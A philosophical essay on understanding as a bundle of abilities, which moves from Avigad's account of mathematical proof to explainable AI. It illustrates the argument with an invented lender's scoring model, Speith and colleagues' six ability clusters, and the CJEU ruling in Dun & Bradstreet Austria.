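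Euclid can justify every step by an axiom or an earlier result, except the one marked by the word "clearly", where the reader relies on the diagram. The philosopher Kenneth Manders had observed that such inferences depend only on relations such as which side of a line a point lies on, never on exact lengths or angles in the drawing. Avigad, Edward Dean and John Mumma built on this to analyse which inferences from diagrams Euclid's practice allows. Here, F lies on the same side of the line CD as E, and on the same side of the line AC as D. By definition, F therefore lies inside the angle ACD, so the angle ACF is smaller than ACD.

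The three of them described a competence and did not try to explain how readers keep track of these relations as they look at the page. Avigad points out that, with the description available, psychologists can investigate how people make such inferences, and computer scientists can train AI systems to write proofs in Euclid's style. Both groups need to know what counts as correct reasoning before they can study how people or machines do it.

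This is the best argument for his claim about method, because it shows that one can describe an ability precisely while knowing very little about its causes. His other argument is that the approach matches our intuitions. If we ask people what they mean when they say that a student understands complex analysis, they will probably describe problems the student can solve. But they might give the same answer if abilities were only the best evidence of understanding. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021) argue directly for the stronger position that attributing understanding always means attributing relevant abilities.

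The ability approach implies that a program or a community has understanding if it has the relevant abilities, so understanding is not limited to human beings.

### What Avigad takes from AI research

AI researchers have had to produce mathematical abilities, not just describe them. Avigad finds two views of understanding in their work. In symbolic AI, where programmers supply explicit rules, understanding means having suitable algorithms and representations, along with rules of thumb for using them. In machine learning, it means having learned from experience to recognize patterns and put together strategies.

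Avigad takes the idea of modularity from the symbolic tradition. Software engineers divide a large program into parts that people can use without knowing what goes on inside them. Mathematicians similarly divide a long proof into lemmas, smaller results that they prove separately. Avigad compares the reasoner to a worker assembling a machine at a table. Only a few parts fit on the table at once, with more on the shelves nearby and the rest in a warehouse. If the design is modular, the worker can finish one section, clear it away and start on another. Limited space is also a problem for people, who can hold only a little in short-term memory, and for programs that search for proofs among many known facts.

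The norm in the second proof is a module in this sense. Once a reader knows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms, she can forget about conjugates. In the algebraic proof, she has to keep track of four letters and all their products until the last line.

The right extra definition or lemma can make a proof much shorter, but symbolic programs are poorly equipped to find such modules for themselves and soon face too many possible steps to search. Avigad had suspected a similar gap in his own work, conceding in 2006 that by concentrating on rules and procedures he might "miss the conceptual forest for the syntactic trees". He says he didn't then see how to say anything substantial about intuition and insight.

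Avigad uses machine learning to think about these abilities. In one early study he cites, researchers trained a model to write formal proofs and found that it did better if it had first learned from a large amount of informal text from the internet. This surprised people who thought formal proof was only a matter of rules, and Avigad concludes that even tasks governed by rules often require insight that comes from wider experience. In another study, a language model sketched a proof and a symbolic program filled in the details. Researchers in both machine learning and symbolic AI still treat reasoning as a sequence of steps. Language models solve mathematical problems better when they work step by step, and some systems do better on a hard problem if they first invent and solve easier versions of it.

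Avigad doesn't claim to have reconciled the two pictures, and he regards the question of how precise rules emerge from experience as an open philosophical problem. He also says that the rules a neural network learns are distributed across its parameters and impossible to describe explicitly. That is too sweeping, since Olah and his colleagues described the curve detectors in InceptionV1 well enough for one of the researchers to build a copy by hand. But it is true of most of what large networks do, at least for now.

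### From theorems to a model's outputs

Avigad's preprint is about mathematical reasoning and does not discuss how to explain the outputs of AI systems. The AI systems he mentions do mathematics, and nobody in his examples tries to find out why a system gave one answer rather than another. Anyone who wants to apply his approach to XAI has to check which parts of it depend on the subject being mathematics.

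Avigad's treatment of multiple proofs extends easily to explanations. An output can have several true explanations, just as a theorem can have several proofs, and we can compare them by what they enable people to do. This is a reason to prefer the lender's two rules to the enormous table of scores, since a person with the rules can do more than look up scores one at a time. In a passage that Avigad quotes, the mathematician William Thurston describes people who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list. People given the table of scores would probably be disappointed in the same way.

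The idea that abilities depend on other abilities is also useful. The applicant who knew only the lender's first rule could do its arithmetic but could not tell when it applied, so a longer account of the arithmetic would not have helped her. As with the child who wrote 312, we don't have to know how she remembers the rule. She may think of it as a formula, or recall what happened to two of her friends.

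Faithfulness needs a separate argument. In mathematics, any correct proof will do. Richard Dedekind published four versions of his proof of one theorem about factorization in the nineteenth century, and he was free to reorganize the argument each time because a proof does not have to describe a process that produced the theorem. A faithful explanation of a loan refusal must follow the particular calculation that the lender's model used. Somebody who rewrites that calculation to make it clearer may end up describing a different model, like the surrogate that attributed refusals to the applicant's district. That surrogate let people predict most decisions, so we can rule it out only by adding abilities to the bundle, such as predicting the effect of changing one feature alone, or by requiring faithfulness as a separate condition.

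Generalization is also safer in mathematics. The proof of the theorem about sums of squares guarantees that it holds for all integers, so a reader can apply what she has learned to numbers that no one has tried. A trained model has no such guarantee, and no amount of skill with small debts would have prepared the applicant for the lender's second rule. Mathematicians can also reorganize a theory into modules that are easy to handle separately, whereas a network's organization comes from its training and may not include any convenient modules.

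Mathematicians also largely share their goals, so it is often clear which abilities matter and who should have them. Neither is clear with AI models, because the people involved want different things. The applicant wants a loan, a regulator wants to know whether the lender broke the law, and an engineer wants to repair the model. An explanation that helps one of them may be useless to the others. If understanding can belong to a community, a lender whose engineers can answer any question about the model understands it, even when the applicant can do nothing with the letter she received. That might be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether anyone has the model under control. An argument that the applicant herself should gain some of these abilities would have to rest on what the lender owes her, which a theory of mathematical understanding doesn't need to consider.

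## Whether understanding is more than ability

On the ability approach, even a computer program could understand the lender's model. Many people would hesitate to say this, however well the program answered questions, because they think understanding is more than the ability to give good answers. In *The Mark of Understanding*, Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021) defend the ability view against this intuition. They propose that someone understands a thing if they have enough of the abilities appropriate to it in a given context. A feeling of insight may help a person acquire these abilities, but it isn't what we attribute to her when we say she understands.

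### Right answers from a table

Suppose a clerk has the enormous table of the lender's scores. She can look up any score but doesn't know how the lender calculates it, so it seems wrong to say she understands the model.

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove discuss a simpler case, a student who has memorized the answers to a few questions. They accept that the student has an ability but say it is much too narrow. Someone who understands the subject can also rephrase the answer, apply it to a practical problem, recover from a mistake and criticize other people's. They treat lucky guesses the same way, since a guesser is unlikely to keep being right when the questions change.

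The clerk has a wider range than the student, but she would soon fail too. She couldn't spot a misprint in the table or say what would happen to the scores if the lender halved the penalty for late payments, whereas anyone who knew the two rules could do both.

A bigger table makes the objection harder to answer. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible turn in a conversation of limited length. It could answer questions about misprints and penalties as well as any expert, yet Block thought it obvious that the machine would have no intelligence. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove argue that the wider a subject's range of relevant abilities, the harder it is to justify denying that the subject understands, but most people would still deny that Block's machine understands.

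The best reply is that nobody could build the machine, because there are too many possible conversations to store. A real system that handles a wide range of new questions must be doing something other than looking up answers. This is a good reason to trust wide-ranging tests in practice, but it doesn't answer the objection in principle. Defenders of the ability view must either accept that Block's machine would understand or admit that it sometimes matters how a system gets its answers.

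### Understanding that nobody can see

People can also understand something and be unable to show it. An expert with tape over her mouth still understands her subject but cannot explain it. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that an ability concerns what someone would do in suitable circumstances. A glass can be breakable even if it never breaks, and the expert would answer correctly if somebody removed the tape. When a person fails, anyone who still claims she understands has to explain the failure or lower their estimate of her understanding.

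This reply needs a limit on which circumstances count, because a student who has never studied a subject would also answer correctly after a year of lessons. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove quote a suitable limit from the philosopher John Greco, who considers only situations fairly similar to those the person is typically in. Removing the tape puts the expert back in such a situation, whereas a year of lessons would give the student abilities he doesn't have now.

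Permanent paralysis is a harder case. If a mathematician can no longer speak or move, the situations in which she could answer questions are no longer similar to her usual ones. But she may still work out the next step of a proof in her head, which seems to be an ability even though no one can observe it. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove cannot easily accept this, because they hold that claims about understanding always reduce to claims about potential outward performance. Avigad can, because nobody has to express the steps of reasoning he describes. The ability view is more plausible if it counts abilities to think as well as to speak and act.

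Some experts perform well but can't explain how. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that understanding something requires understanding that you understand it. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove think this is too strict. They cite the mathematician Reuben Hersh, who said that students learn to prove things by watching their professors, who can't say what "prove" means. It would be odd to conclude that mathematicians don't understand proof. On the ability view, they lack one valuable ability, putting their understanding into words, so they understand proof less than they might.

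Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding* (2024), agrees that understanding is an ability but sets further requirements for scientific understanding. On her definition, an ability is a disposition to do something successfully by the relevant standards, people learn it in a particular social setting, and they can never make explicit everything they do when exercising it. For her, understanding is the ability to make sense of a phenomenon, and scientists exercise it by grasping how the phenomenon relates to other things and articulating an explanation.

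According to Delarivière and Van Kerkhove, a radiologist who reliably recognizes dense tissue in mammograms has some understanding, even if she can't say how she does it. By Höhl's stricter standard, she doesn't yet understand scientifically what distinguishes dense tissue from other tissue. That standard suits science, where other people have to check a result and build on it, and Höhl does not claim that it applies to every kind of understanding.

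### Who decides which abilities count

The philosopher Alison Hills has drawn up a list of abilities for understanding why something is the case. Suppose that q is the reason why p. According to Hills, whose list Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reproduce, a person who understands why p can

- follow somebody else's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in her own words;
- conclude that p, or that p is probable, from the information that q;
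- draw a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′;
- give q as the explanation when told that p;
- give q′ as the explanation when told that p′.

Let p be the refusal of the applicant's loan, and let q be the fact that her income, debt and late payments gave her too low a score. If she knows the lender's first rule, she can follow the explanation, repeat it in her own words and work out that the lender would refuse her. She can also work out that with one late payment she would have been approved. But if the examiner asks her about a "similar" applicant with a debt of 50, she will give the wrong answer. Hills's list doesn't specify how similar the other cases have to be, so whether she passes depends on which cases the examiner chooses.

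Other lists have the same problem, and they differ from one another. Many philosophers emphasize questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Wilkenfeld objects that such questions are no use in mathematics, because mathematical truths could not have been different. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove think he overstates this, since someone who understands why the square root of 2 is irrational can be asked about the square root of 3. Avigad lists eleven abilities for understanding a proof, from giving an outline to drawing a diagram, and leaves the list open with "and so on".

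Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that there is no single correct list of abilities, because people in different fields want different things from understanding. On their view, all cases of understanding share only the fact that the person has the appropriate abilities. One could object that this account is circular, since "appropriate" may just mean "needed for understanding".

We can avoid both circularity and arbitrariness by choosing the abilities according to a purpose that we can state without mentioning understanding. A loan applicant, for example, needs to predict the effects of changes she might make, including taking on a larger debt. The drawback is that there is no answer to whether the applicant understands the model until someone says what the understanding is for.

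Choosing a list of abilities by its purpose still doesn't explain why those abilities tend to go together or how to help someone who lacks several of them. Two other accounts of how people understand proofs explain both better.

### Reconstructing the plan of a proof

Hamami and Morris hold that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing its plan. A plan begins with the intention to prove the theorem, which the proof's author breaks down into smaller and smaller intentions until a single inference is enough to carry out each one. For example, to prove that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n, one can plan to prove it for even numbers, then for odd numbers, and then combine the results. A reader has to recognize this structure and be able to reproduce the decisions behind it. Here the decision is easy to reproduce because treating even and odd numbers separately is a standard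 method.

Their main example is a proof, published by James McKay in 1959, of a theorem about finite groups. One such group is the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, which are three reflections, two rotations and leaving the triangle alone. The theorem is that if a prime number p divides the size of the group, then the number of elements that have no overall effect when done p times is a multiple of p. For the triangle, p can be 2 or 3. Four of the symmetries have no overall effect when done twice (the reflections and leaving it alone), and three have none when done three times (the rotations and leaving it alone).

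McKay takes all the lists of p elements that have no overall effect when done one after another, and counts them in two ways. A reader can check that the counting is right and still wonder why anyone would think of counting these lists. According to Hamami and Morris, such a reader has failed to reproduce the first decision in the proof's plan.

The solution is in McKay's own introduction, which starts with the case where p is 2. In a table with a row and a column for each element, where each cell shows the result of combining the two, every row contains "no effect" exactly once. If doing a and then b has no effect, doing b and then a has no effect either, so the "no effect" cells away from the diagonal come in pairs. If the number of rows is even, the number of "no effect" cells on the diagonal must therefore be even too. These cells belong to the elements that have no effect when done twice.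 McKay's lists extend the idea from pairs to longer sequences.

With a list of abilities, we could say that the puzzled reader cannot motivate the proof, but the plan shows where she got stuck and what information would help her. The plan also explains why someone who can motivate a proof can usually outline it and pick out its key points, because all three abilities draw on the same plan.

This doesn't show that understanding is more than ability, and Hamami and Morris don't say it does. They regard their account as compatible with Avigad's, because they describe the process of coming to understand a proof, while he describes the state a person reaches. Reconstructing a plan also takes abilities, chiefly the ability to work out what to do next.

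They count a complete reconstruction of the plan as full understanding of the proof, which leaves out some abilities that a list would include. A reader could reconstruct the whole plan of the proof that n² + 3n is even without noticing that the expression equals n(n + 3), where one factor is always even, and that any odd number could therefore replace 3. She would understand the proof fully by their standard but not by Avigad's, since his list includes the ability to generalize.

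### What readers supply for themselves

Another account uses frames, an idea that Marvin Minsky introduced to AI in 1974. A frame is a data structure for a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party. It has slots to be filled in, some with default values that people assume unless they learn otherwise. If we hear that John bought a car, we assume that somebody sold it to him. On this account, readers of mathematics have frames for common proof methods and for familiar objects such as the whole numbers, and use them to fill in what a written proof leaves out.

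To prove that no positive whole numbers satisfy x² + y² = 3(z² + u²), a trained reader may need only the hint "take the solution with the smallest x² + y², and find a smaller one". She recognizes a proof by contradiction, and she knows that if there are any solutions, one must have the smallest x² + y², because these sums are positive whole numbers. The rest of the proof is short. Since x² + y² is divisible by 3, x and y must both be divisible by 3, so x = 3a and y = 3b for some positive whole numbers a and b. Substituting these and dividing by 3 gives z² + u² = 3(a² + b²). This is another solution, and its sum z² + u² is smaller than x² + y², which contradicts the choice of the smallest.

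Frames explain how the reader is able to fill the gaps, which a list of abilities does not. Frames also explain why experts can explain proofs to each other in a few words, and why a student can check every line of a proof without seeing how it works. Most of the eleven abilities on Avigad's list seem to depend at least partly on frames, but giving examples and drawing diagrams have little to do with frames.

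Recognizing a frame isn't enough for understanding, because a student may recognize a proof by contradiction without seeing why such proofs work. The evidence that mathematicians use particular frames is also slight. One early test involved only two mathematicians, who rewrote a proof for first-year students and spelled out exactly the parts that the frame predicted.

### The representation behind the abilities

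Frames are a hypothesis about what is in a reader's mind, and they suggest a deeper objection to the ability view. Abilities may be only signs of understanding, as a rash is only a sign of the infection that causes measles. Understanding itself would then consist of a mental representation. On Wilkenfeld's version of this view, roughly, a person understands something if she has a mental representation of it that she could modify slightly to draw useful conclusions. A mechanic, for example, may imagine an engine without its fan belt and work out which parts would stop.

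Avigad places his approach closer to accounts based on representations than to those based on behaviour. Hills favours the view that abilities are part of understanding over the view that understanding gives people those abilities, but she doesn't decide between them.

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove object that if understanding consisted of mental representations, which we can't observe in other people, only Euclid could have known whether he understood geometry. This argument is weak, because doctors diagnosed measles by its signs long before anyone could detect the virus. It is weaker still for neural networks, since researchers can look inside them and change their parts. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove admit that abilities also go beyond what we observe, because no one can test a person in every possible circumstance. They answer that when we watch someone perform, we at least observe part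 of what her ability consists in.

Their much better argument is that we could identify the right representations only by finding out which ones enable people to do geometry. If a brilliant geometer turned out to have quite different mental states from everyone else, we would conclude that there is more than one way to represent geometry, not that she fails to understand it. Measles is different, because a patient who has the rash but not the infection doesn't have measles. Representations can therefore explain why someone has an ability, but whether that person understands depends on the ability itself. The difficult exception is Block's machine, because learning about its stored replies would change most people's minds about whether it understands.

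Höhl keeps a mental element within the ability view. She holds that grasping a relation means becoming aware of it, which has to happen before anyone can reason about it. She rejects Christoph Baumberger and Stephen Grimm's proposal that grasping is itself a set of reasoning abilities.

However, an example she quotes from Baumberger and two colleagues fits their proposal better than hers. A climate scientist tells her young son that the Earth has warmed because of greenhouse gases. He believes her, but when someone asks why the Earth has warmed, he can only repeat what she said. He is already aware of the relation in some sense, because he can state it, but he can't draw any conclusions from it, such as what would happen if people burned less coal.

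### Machines with the same abilities

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove are willing to say that a machine with the right abilities understands. They doubt that having the right mental state before answering is what distinguishes people from calculators. An employer hiring someone to do arithmetic wants to know whether the person will do it well and when it is needed, not what mental state comes first. People have a far wider range of abilities than calculators, which can't explain why multiplication works or notice that someone should have added instead. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove consider such differences to be of degree, not of kind.

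Höhl's definition is less favourable to machines, because it requires people to learn an ability in a particular social setting. She argues that the standards for making sense of something belong to a community, and that only its members can learn them. A model trained on scientists' writing might meet those standards without belonging to the community. Her definition therefore implies that a scientist and a machine could do all the same things and only the scientist would understand. The condition describes well how scientists learn, but it is hard to see why a machine should have to acquire the ability in the same way.

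In 2024, Henk de Regt and three colleagues proposed building a benchmark, or standard test, of scientific understanding for humans and machines. They treat understanding as the ability to perform certain tasks. Their questions would test whether a person or machine can retrieve relevant information, arrange it into an explanation, and infer how things would differ in other circumstances.

Höhl discusses a case from the philosopher Mark Newman that shows how these tasks differ. Muons are unstable particles with a lifetime of about 2.2 microseconds, but some survive a journey of 333 microseconds from the upper atmosphere to the ground. They travel at almost the speed of light, and according to Einstein's special theory of relativity, a fast-moving muon lasts longer as measured from the ground. Newman points out that any competent English speaker could learn this explanation and repeat it without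 understanding the phenomenon.

A test could ask someone to state a muon's lifetime, explain how muons reach the ground, and say what would happen if they travelled at half the speed of light. Newman's English speaker could answer the first two questions from memory. To answer the last, she would need to work out that such a muon typically lasts only about 2.5 microseconds and travels less than 400 metres in that time, so it would almost certainly decay before reaching the ground.

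One objection to a benchmark like this is that a machine may have memorized more than its examiners realize. Even a correct answer about slower muons might come from memory if the question or a close variant was in the training data. Examiners can reduce this risk by writing new questions and keeping them secret.

It is harder to compare the results of people and machines. Teachers know from experience that a student who answers a hard question can probably answer certain easier ones, so they can learn a lot from a short examination. They can't assume that a machine's abilities go together in the same way, so a machine may need a much longer test. The total score would also depend on how many points each kind of question earned. A machine that retrieved facts perfectly but inferred little could tie with a student who did the reverse, but their equal scores wouldn't show that they understood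 equally well.

In earlier work, De Regt held that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. But exact calculation may be easiest for a computer, and it would be strange to say that it understands less for that reason. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove criticize the condition even when it is applied to people. They suspect that De Regt wanted to exclude students who calculate without knowing what they are doing, but such students would not understand any more if their calculations were less exact.

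Even if a machine got a perfect score on a test of understanding, its users would understand no more than before. After Appel and Haken's computer proof about colouring maps, the mathematician Frank Bonsall complained that people could not achieve "our own personal understanding" if part of the argument was hidden in a box. His complaint would still apply if the computer understood every step.

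## Abilities as the aim of explainable AI

If understanding a model means having certain abilities, XAI researchers need to say which abilities their explanations should give people. In 2024, Speith and colleagues proposed that someone who understands an aspect of an AI system typically has one or more of six kinds of ability: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Other things being equal, the greater a person's ability of any of these kinds, the better they understand the system.

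The proposal has a practical purpose. Ethicists and lawyers ask for AI that people can understand, and computer scientists publish methods that are supposed to provide it, but they may not mean the same thing by "understand". Speith and colleagues look for a concept that all of them can use, and they judge candidates by four criteria:

- **Interdisciplinary motivation.** The concept should draw on several disciplines and make sense to researchers in all of them.
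- **Versatility.** It should distinguish the kinds of understanding that different people need.
- **Operationalizability.** Researchers should be able to measure it in experiments.
- **Link to desiderata.** It should show how understanding helps to secure what society wants from AI systems, such as fairness or accountability.

### Six kinds of ability

Speith and colleagues base their case for abilities on a survey of several disciplines, starting with the work of philosophers such as Hills and De Regt. They do not draw on Avigad. Psychologists have tested people's understanding of everyday objects by asking them to draw diagrams explaining how the objects work. Teachers use Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 ranking of educational goals whose revised version runs from remembering to creating. In AI and causal inference, Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie describe a ladder with three rungs, which rises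 from noticing associations to intervening to reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different.

Speith and colleagues take the much-overlapping contents of these lists as support for a shared concept of understanding based on abilities. The support is weaker than it looks, because researchers in most of these fields need something to measure and can measure abilities whether or not understanding consists of them.

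The six kinds of ability, which they call clusters, are:

- **Recognizing** means knowing what a piece of information stands for, for example that the number beside a job applicant's name is her rank. Most studies take this ability for granted, either by choosing participants who know the format or by teaching it to them beforehand.
- **Assessing** means judging accurately when an output, or another aspect of the system, is inadequate. In one test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between equally accurate classifiers that worked in different ways.
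- **Predicting** means anticipating what the system will do. Experimenters test it by showing people new inputs and asking for the outputs.
- **Intervening** means acting on a system to achieve a goal, by changing either its input or its workings. Piltaver and colleagues asked people which values they would have to change to make a decision tree give a different answer.
- **Explaining** means stating the causes of an output or describing how the system's parts interact. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it by asking people to find out why a classifier was failing.
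- **Designing** means specifying the parts of a system and how they work together to meet given requirements. Training a deep network doesn't count, because the engineer doesn't specify how it works.

Speith and colleagues know of no experiment that tests designing, but they suggest that building part of a network by hand, as Olah's team did with the curve detector, could serve as one.

Speith and colleagues arrange the clusters in a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom and designing at the top. Intervening and explaining share a level. Predicting is lower than intervening because it only requires reasoning from inputs to outputs, whereas intervening requires starting from a desired output and working back to the changes that would produce it. The order is only a tendency, since a programmer who knows nothing about lending might explain exactly how a model reached a score without being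 able to assess whether the score was reasonable. They also warn against always aiming for the top, since people may need only one of the simpler abilities.

They accept that abilities may be neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding in a demanding philosophical sense. Unlike Avigad, they claim only that abilities are a useful way to specify understanding in XAI, and they think good tests can usually catch people who are parroting or guessing.

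The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that XAI needs a concept of understanding. She thinks researchers should aim directly at fairness, safety or whatever else they want from a system. Speith and colleagues reply that a lack of understanding hinders many of these goals, so it makes sense to study it once instead of separately for each goal. A system may also be fair without anyone being able to know it. Their reply depends on knowing which abilities serve which goals, which they mostly leave to future research.

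### The six abilities and the loan model

In the invented lender's model, each ability can be turned into a task for the refused applicant. She has an income of 45, a recorded debt of 30 and two late payments. Suppose her letter gives either a single counterfactual, that she would have got the loan with one fewer late payment, or the full rule, with both formulas and the pass mark of 20.

| Ability | Task | Success | Is the counterfactual enough? | Is the full rule enough? |
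|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Say in her own words what the letter tells her | Her account matches the letter | Yes, in plain language | Only if she can read a formula |
| Assessing | Tell whether the refusal was a mistake, if her true debt was 10 | She disputes the refusal on that ground | No | Yes |
| Predicting | Predict the lender's decisions on ten new applications, five with debts above 40 | At least nine are right | No | Yes |
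| Intervening | Make a change that will get her the loan | The lender approves her next application | No, because she can't undo a late payment | Yes, if such a change is within her means |
| Explaining | Tell a man with an income of 60, a debt of 44 and no late payments why the lender refused him | She says that the lender deducted his whole debt, and that he would have passed if it had deducted half | No | Yes |
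| Designing | Write a new rule that has no sudden drop in score at a debt of 40 and keeps defaults below a stated level | The rule meets both conditions when tested on new loans | No | No |

The full rule does much better overall, but not on every task. An applicant who can't follow a formula may learn more from one plain sentence.

The counterfactual fails the assessing task even though it is true of the application as the lender recorded it. It directs the applicant's attention to her late payments, which the lender recorded correctly, rather than to her debt, which it got wrong. With the full rule and her true debt, she can calculate 45 − 5 − 20 = 20 and see that she should have passed. She could also detect the mistake if the lender offered several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues advise. For example, she would learn from a letter stating that a debt of 10 would have been enough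 that the recorded figure was wrong and that it mattered to the decision.

She might also want to assess whether the lender should count the whole of a debt above 40. Neither explanation helps with this, because the answer depends on how often people with larger debts fail to repay.

Designing requires the same kind of information. An engineer with the full rule could remove the sudden drop by deducting half of the first 40 of debt and all debt above 40. For someone with an income of 60 and one late payment, raising the debt from 40 to 41 would then lower the score from 30 to 29 instead of to 9. But the new rule would approve more people with large debts, and the engineer can't tell from the old rule whether they would repay. The full rule is enough to rebuild the existing model. Speith and colleagues might count that as designing, since they regard a complete account of a system's parts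 and interactions as essentially a design for it.

The standards of success are partly a matter of choice. Nine correct predictions out of ten is a reasonable pass mark if the lender would approve about half of the ten applications. But if it would refuse nine, someone could pass by answering "refused" every time.

### Comprehension and enabledness

Buschmeier and colleagues divide understanding into two types instead of six. The two are comprehension ("knowing that") and enabledness ("knowing how"), and each can be shallow or deep. They illustrate the division with a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles", reducing a counter by one for each verse.

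A student with shallow comprehension knows that the program repeats certain lines as long as the counter is above zero. With deep comprehension, she also sees that the repeated lines change the counter that controls the repetition, and she may notice that the program will eventually print "1 bottles". If she has shallow enabledness, she can make the song start at 77. With deep enabledness, she can restructure the program to correct the grammar.

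In the loan example too, an applicant can have comprehension or enabledness without the other. Suppose a friend tells the refused applicant to pay off 20 of her debt and apply again. If she does, she will get the loan without knowing why the advice worked. Another applicant may read that the lender is stricter about large debts and still not know what to do.

Speith and colleagues have no separate category for knowing that something is the case. In their account, a person shows such knowledge through what she can recognize, predict or explain. This omission seems to matter little for testing, since an examiner can find out what someone comprehends only by asking her to do something. Buschmeier and colleagues' own example of deep comprehension, noticing the error in "1 bottles", would count as assessing for Speith and colleagues.

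The division between comprehension and enabledness is more helpful to someone writing an explanation, who has to decide whether to give the reader information, instructions or both. Buschmeier and colleagues think that the two usually depend on each other, and that people need deep forms of both to have agency. But they add that a long explanation can annoy someone who wants only a simple fact or a single action.

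They also use "knowledge" more loosely than most philosophers, counting the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe as socially shared knowledge. Under this usage, an applicant could have comprehension of her refusal and still be wrong about the reason for it. False enabledness is easier to detect, because the lender would turn down her next application.

### Turning abilities into requirements

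*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) uses the abilities proposed by Speith and colleagues to write requirements for self-explainable systems, which explain their own behaviour. It says that a representative member of a target group understands something if and only if that person has one or more abilities related to understanding. It then turns two of these abilities into requirements. The first is that any representative of the target group must be able to comprehend how information is presented, and the second is that any representative must be able to interpret its content.

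Other requirements concern the system, which must, for instance, have some means of producing explanations and should be able to adjust their timing and scope. An explanation must also be correct, which Leue and colleagues define as deducible from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, and the explanation must measurably help the target group to understand. They include both requirements in their definition of an explanation as provably correct information that measurably contributes to a representative person's understanding.

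This definition combines conditions that are often treated as competing. The printout of a network's weights is correct, but it doesn't count as an explanation because it doesn't help radiologists. The surrogate model that attributed refusals to the applicant's district is easy to follow, but it doesn't count either because it is false.

But the condition for understanding is too weak. An applicant who can read the word "refused" has the ability to recognize an output, so by this condition she already understands her refusal. A useful requirement has to specify which ability is needed. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) come closer in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, where they hold that whether understanding is adequate depends on the recipient, the object and the purpose. For the lender, such a requirement might be that nine in ten refused applicants can name a realistic change that would get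 them the loan after reading the letter. The lender could test a draft on volunteers before sending it.

Zhu and colleagues also want engineers to collect evidence of people's understanding separately from evidence that the system's output is right. For example, a lender may prove that its scores are accurate without learning anything about what applicants understand. Zhu and colleagues add that a requirement for understanding might change what a system investigates or stores, as well as what it displays.

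Provable correctness is a demanding requirement. Leue and colleagues argue that completely correct explanations are possible for systems like their running example, a smart coffee machine, because such systems correspond to models from the ground up. General claims about a trained network are much harder to prove, as Gross and colleagues found even with transformers that only pick the largest of four numbers. An engineer can, however, check a single counterfactual with one more run.

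Neither set of proposals has much supporting evidence yet. Leue and colleagues illustrate theirs with two imagined traffic scenarios. In one, an ambulance driver asks for the safest way through a junction, and the system sends him a route and live images so that he can check it. The images are a good way to support assessing, but nobody measured whether a driver could use them in time. Zhu and colleagues also rely on two hypothetical cases, and say that these do not show that the approach is effective.

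### Why different people need different abilities

Engineers can't choose the right ability until they know what people will use it for. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge distinguishes XAI's proximate aim from its ultimate aim. He borrows the terms from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who used them to explain why a warbler migrated on 25 August. The proximate cause was the arrival of cold air, and the ultimate causes included the lack of food in winter. In XAI, the proximate aim is to explain some aspect of a model to certain people. Boge argues that the ultimate aim depends on the context in which they use the model.

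One of Boge's examples comes from medicine. Speakers at a conference asked the audience to imagine that they needed cancer surgery. They could choose a human surgeon and a 15% chance of dying, or a robot and a 2% chance, but nobody could tell them how the robot worked. All but one chose the human. According to Boge, the ultimate aim of explaining medical AI is for patients to accept the most reliable methods, or simply to save lives.

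He thinks the ultimate aim in science is to understand the phenomenon, so the model matters only as a means to that understanding. Physicists, for instance, have looked for variables they already understand that reproduce the decisions of a machine-learning model. A physicist who wants to do this needs to be able to explain the phenomenon in terms of those variables, an ability that a patient choosing a surgeon doesn't need.

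The medical example shows why stating the ultimate aim isn't enough. If patients only had to accept the robot, a comforting falsehood might work as well as the truth. But Boge specifies that patients should consent, which requires some ability to assess whether the robot deserves their trust. Speith and colleagues similarly say that it is ethically better for explanations to increase trust only through this ability.

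Boge also discusses a hiring system that ranks a Black woman called April last. If the human resources department can see that her race influenced the ranking, the person who rejects her becomes responsible for the decision. The ultimate aim here is to establish who is accountable. Speith and colleagues use the same character to show that different people need different abilities:

- April has to assess whether her race or sex affected her own rejection.
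- An auditor called Sam has to assess statistics about the system's decisions and predict that they will stay fair.
- If the system is unfair, a developer has to intervene in its workings.

The context often sets an aim that everyone shares, as Boge says, but each person's role determines which ability serves it. People in the same context may also have conflicting aims. The refused applicant wants a letter that helps her find mistakes, while the lender may prefer one that discourages complaints. Speith and colleagues warn that such conflicts give those who provide explanations an incentive to create a false sense of understanding. Applicants therefore have a reason to want the law to specify what the letter must do for them.

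### The Court of Justice on explaining a credit score

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had relied on the assessment, made by Dun & Bradstreet, to refuse an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good.

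Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought that Dun & Bradstreet had to give CK the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought it should also give her a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the company had to disclose under EU law.

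The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company has to give this explanation even when the calculation is complex. The explanation had to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

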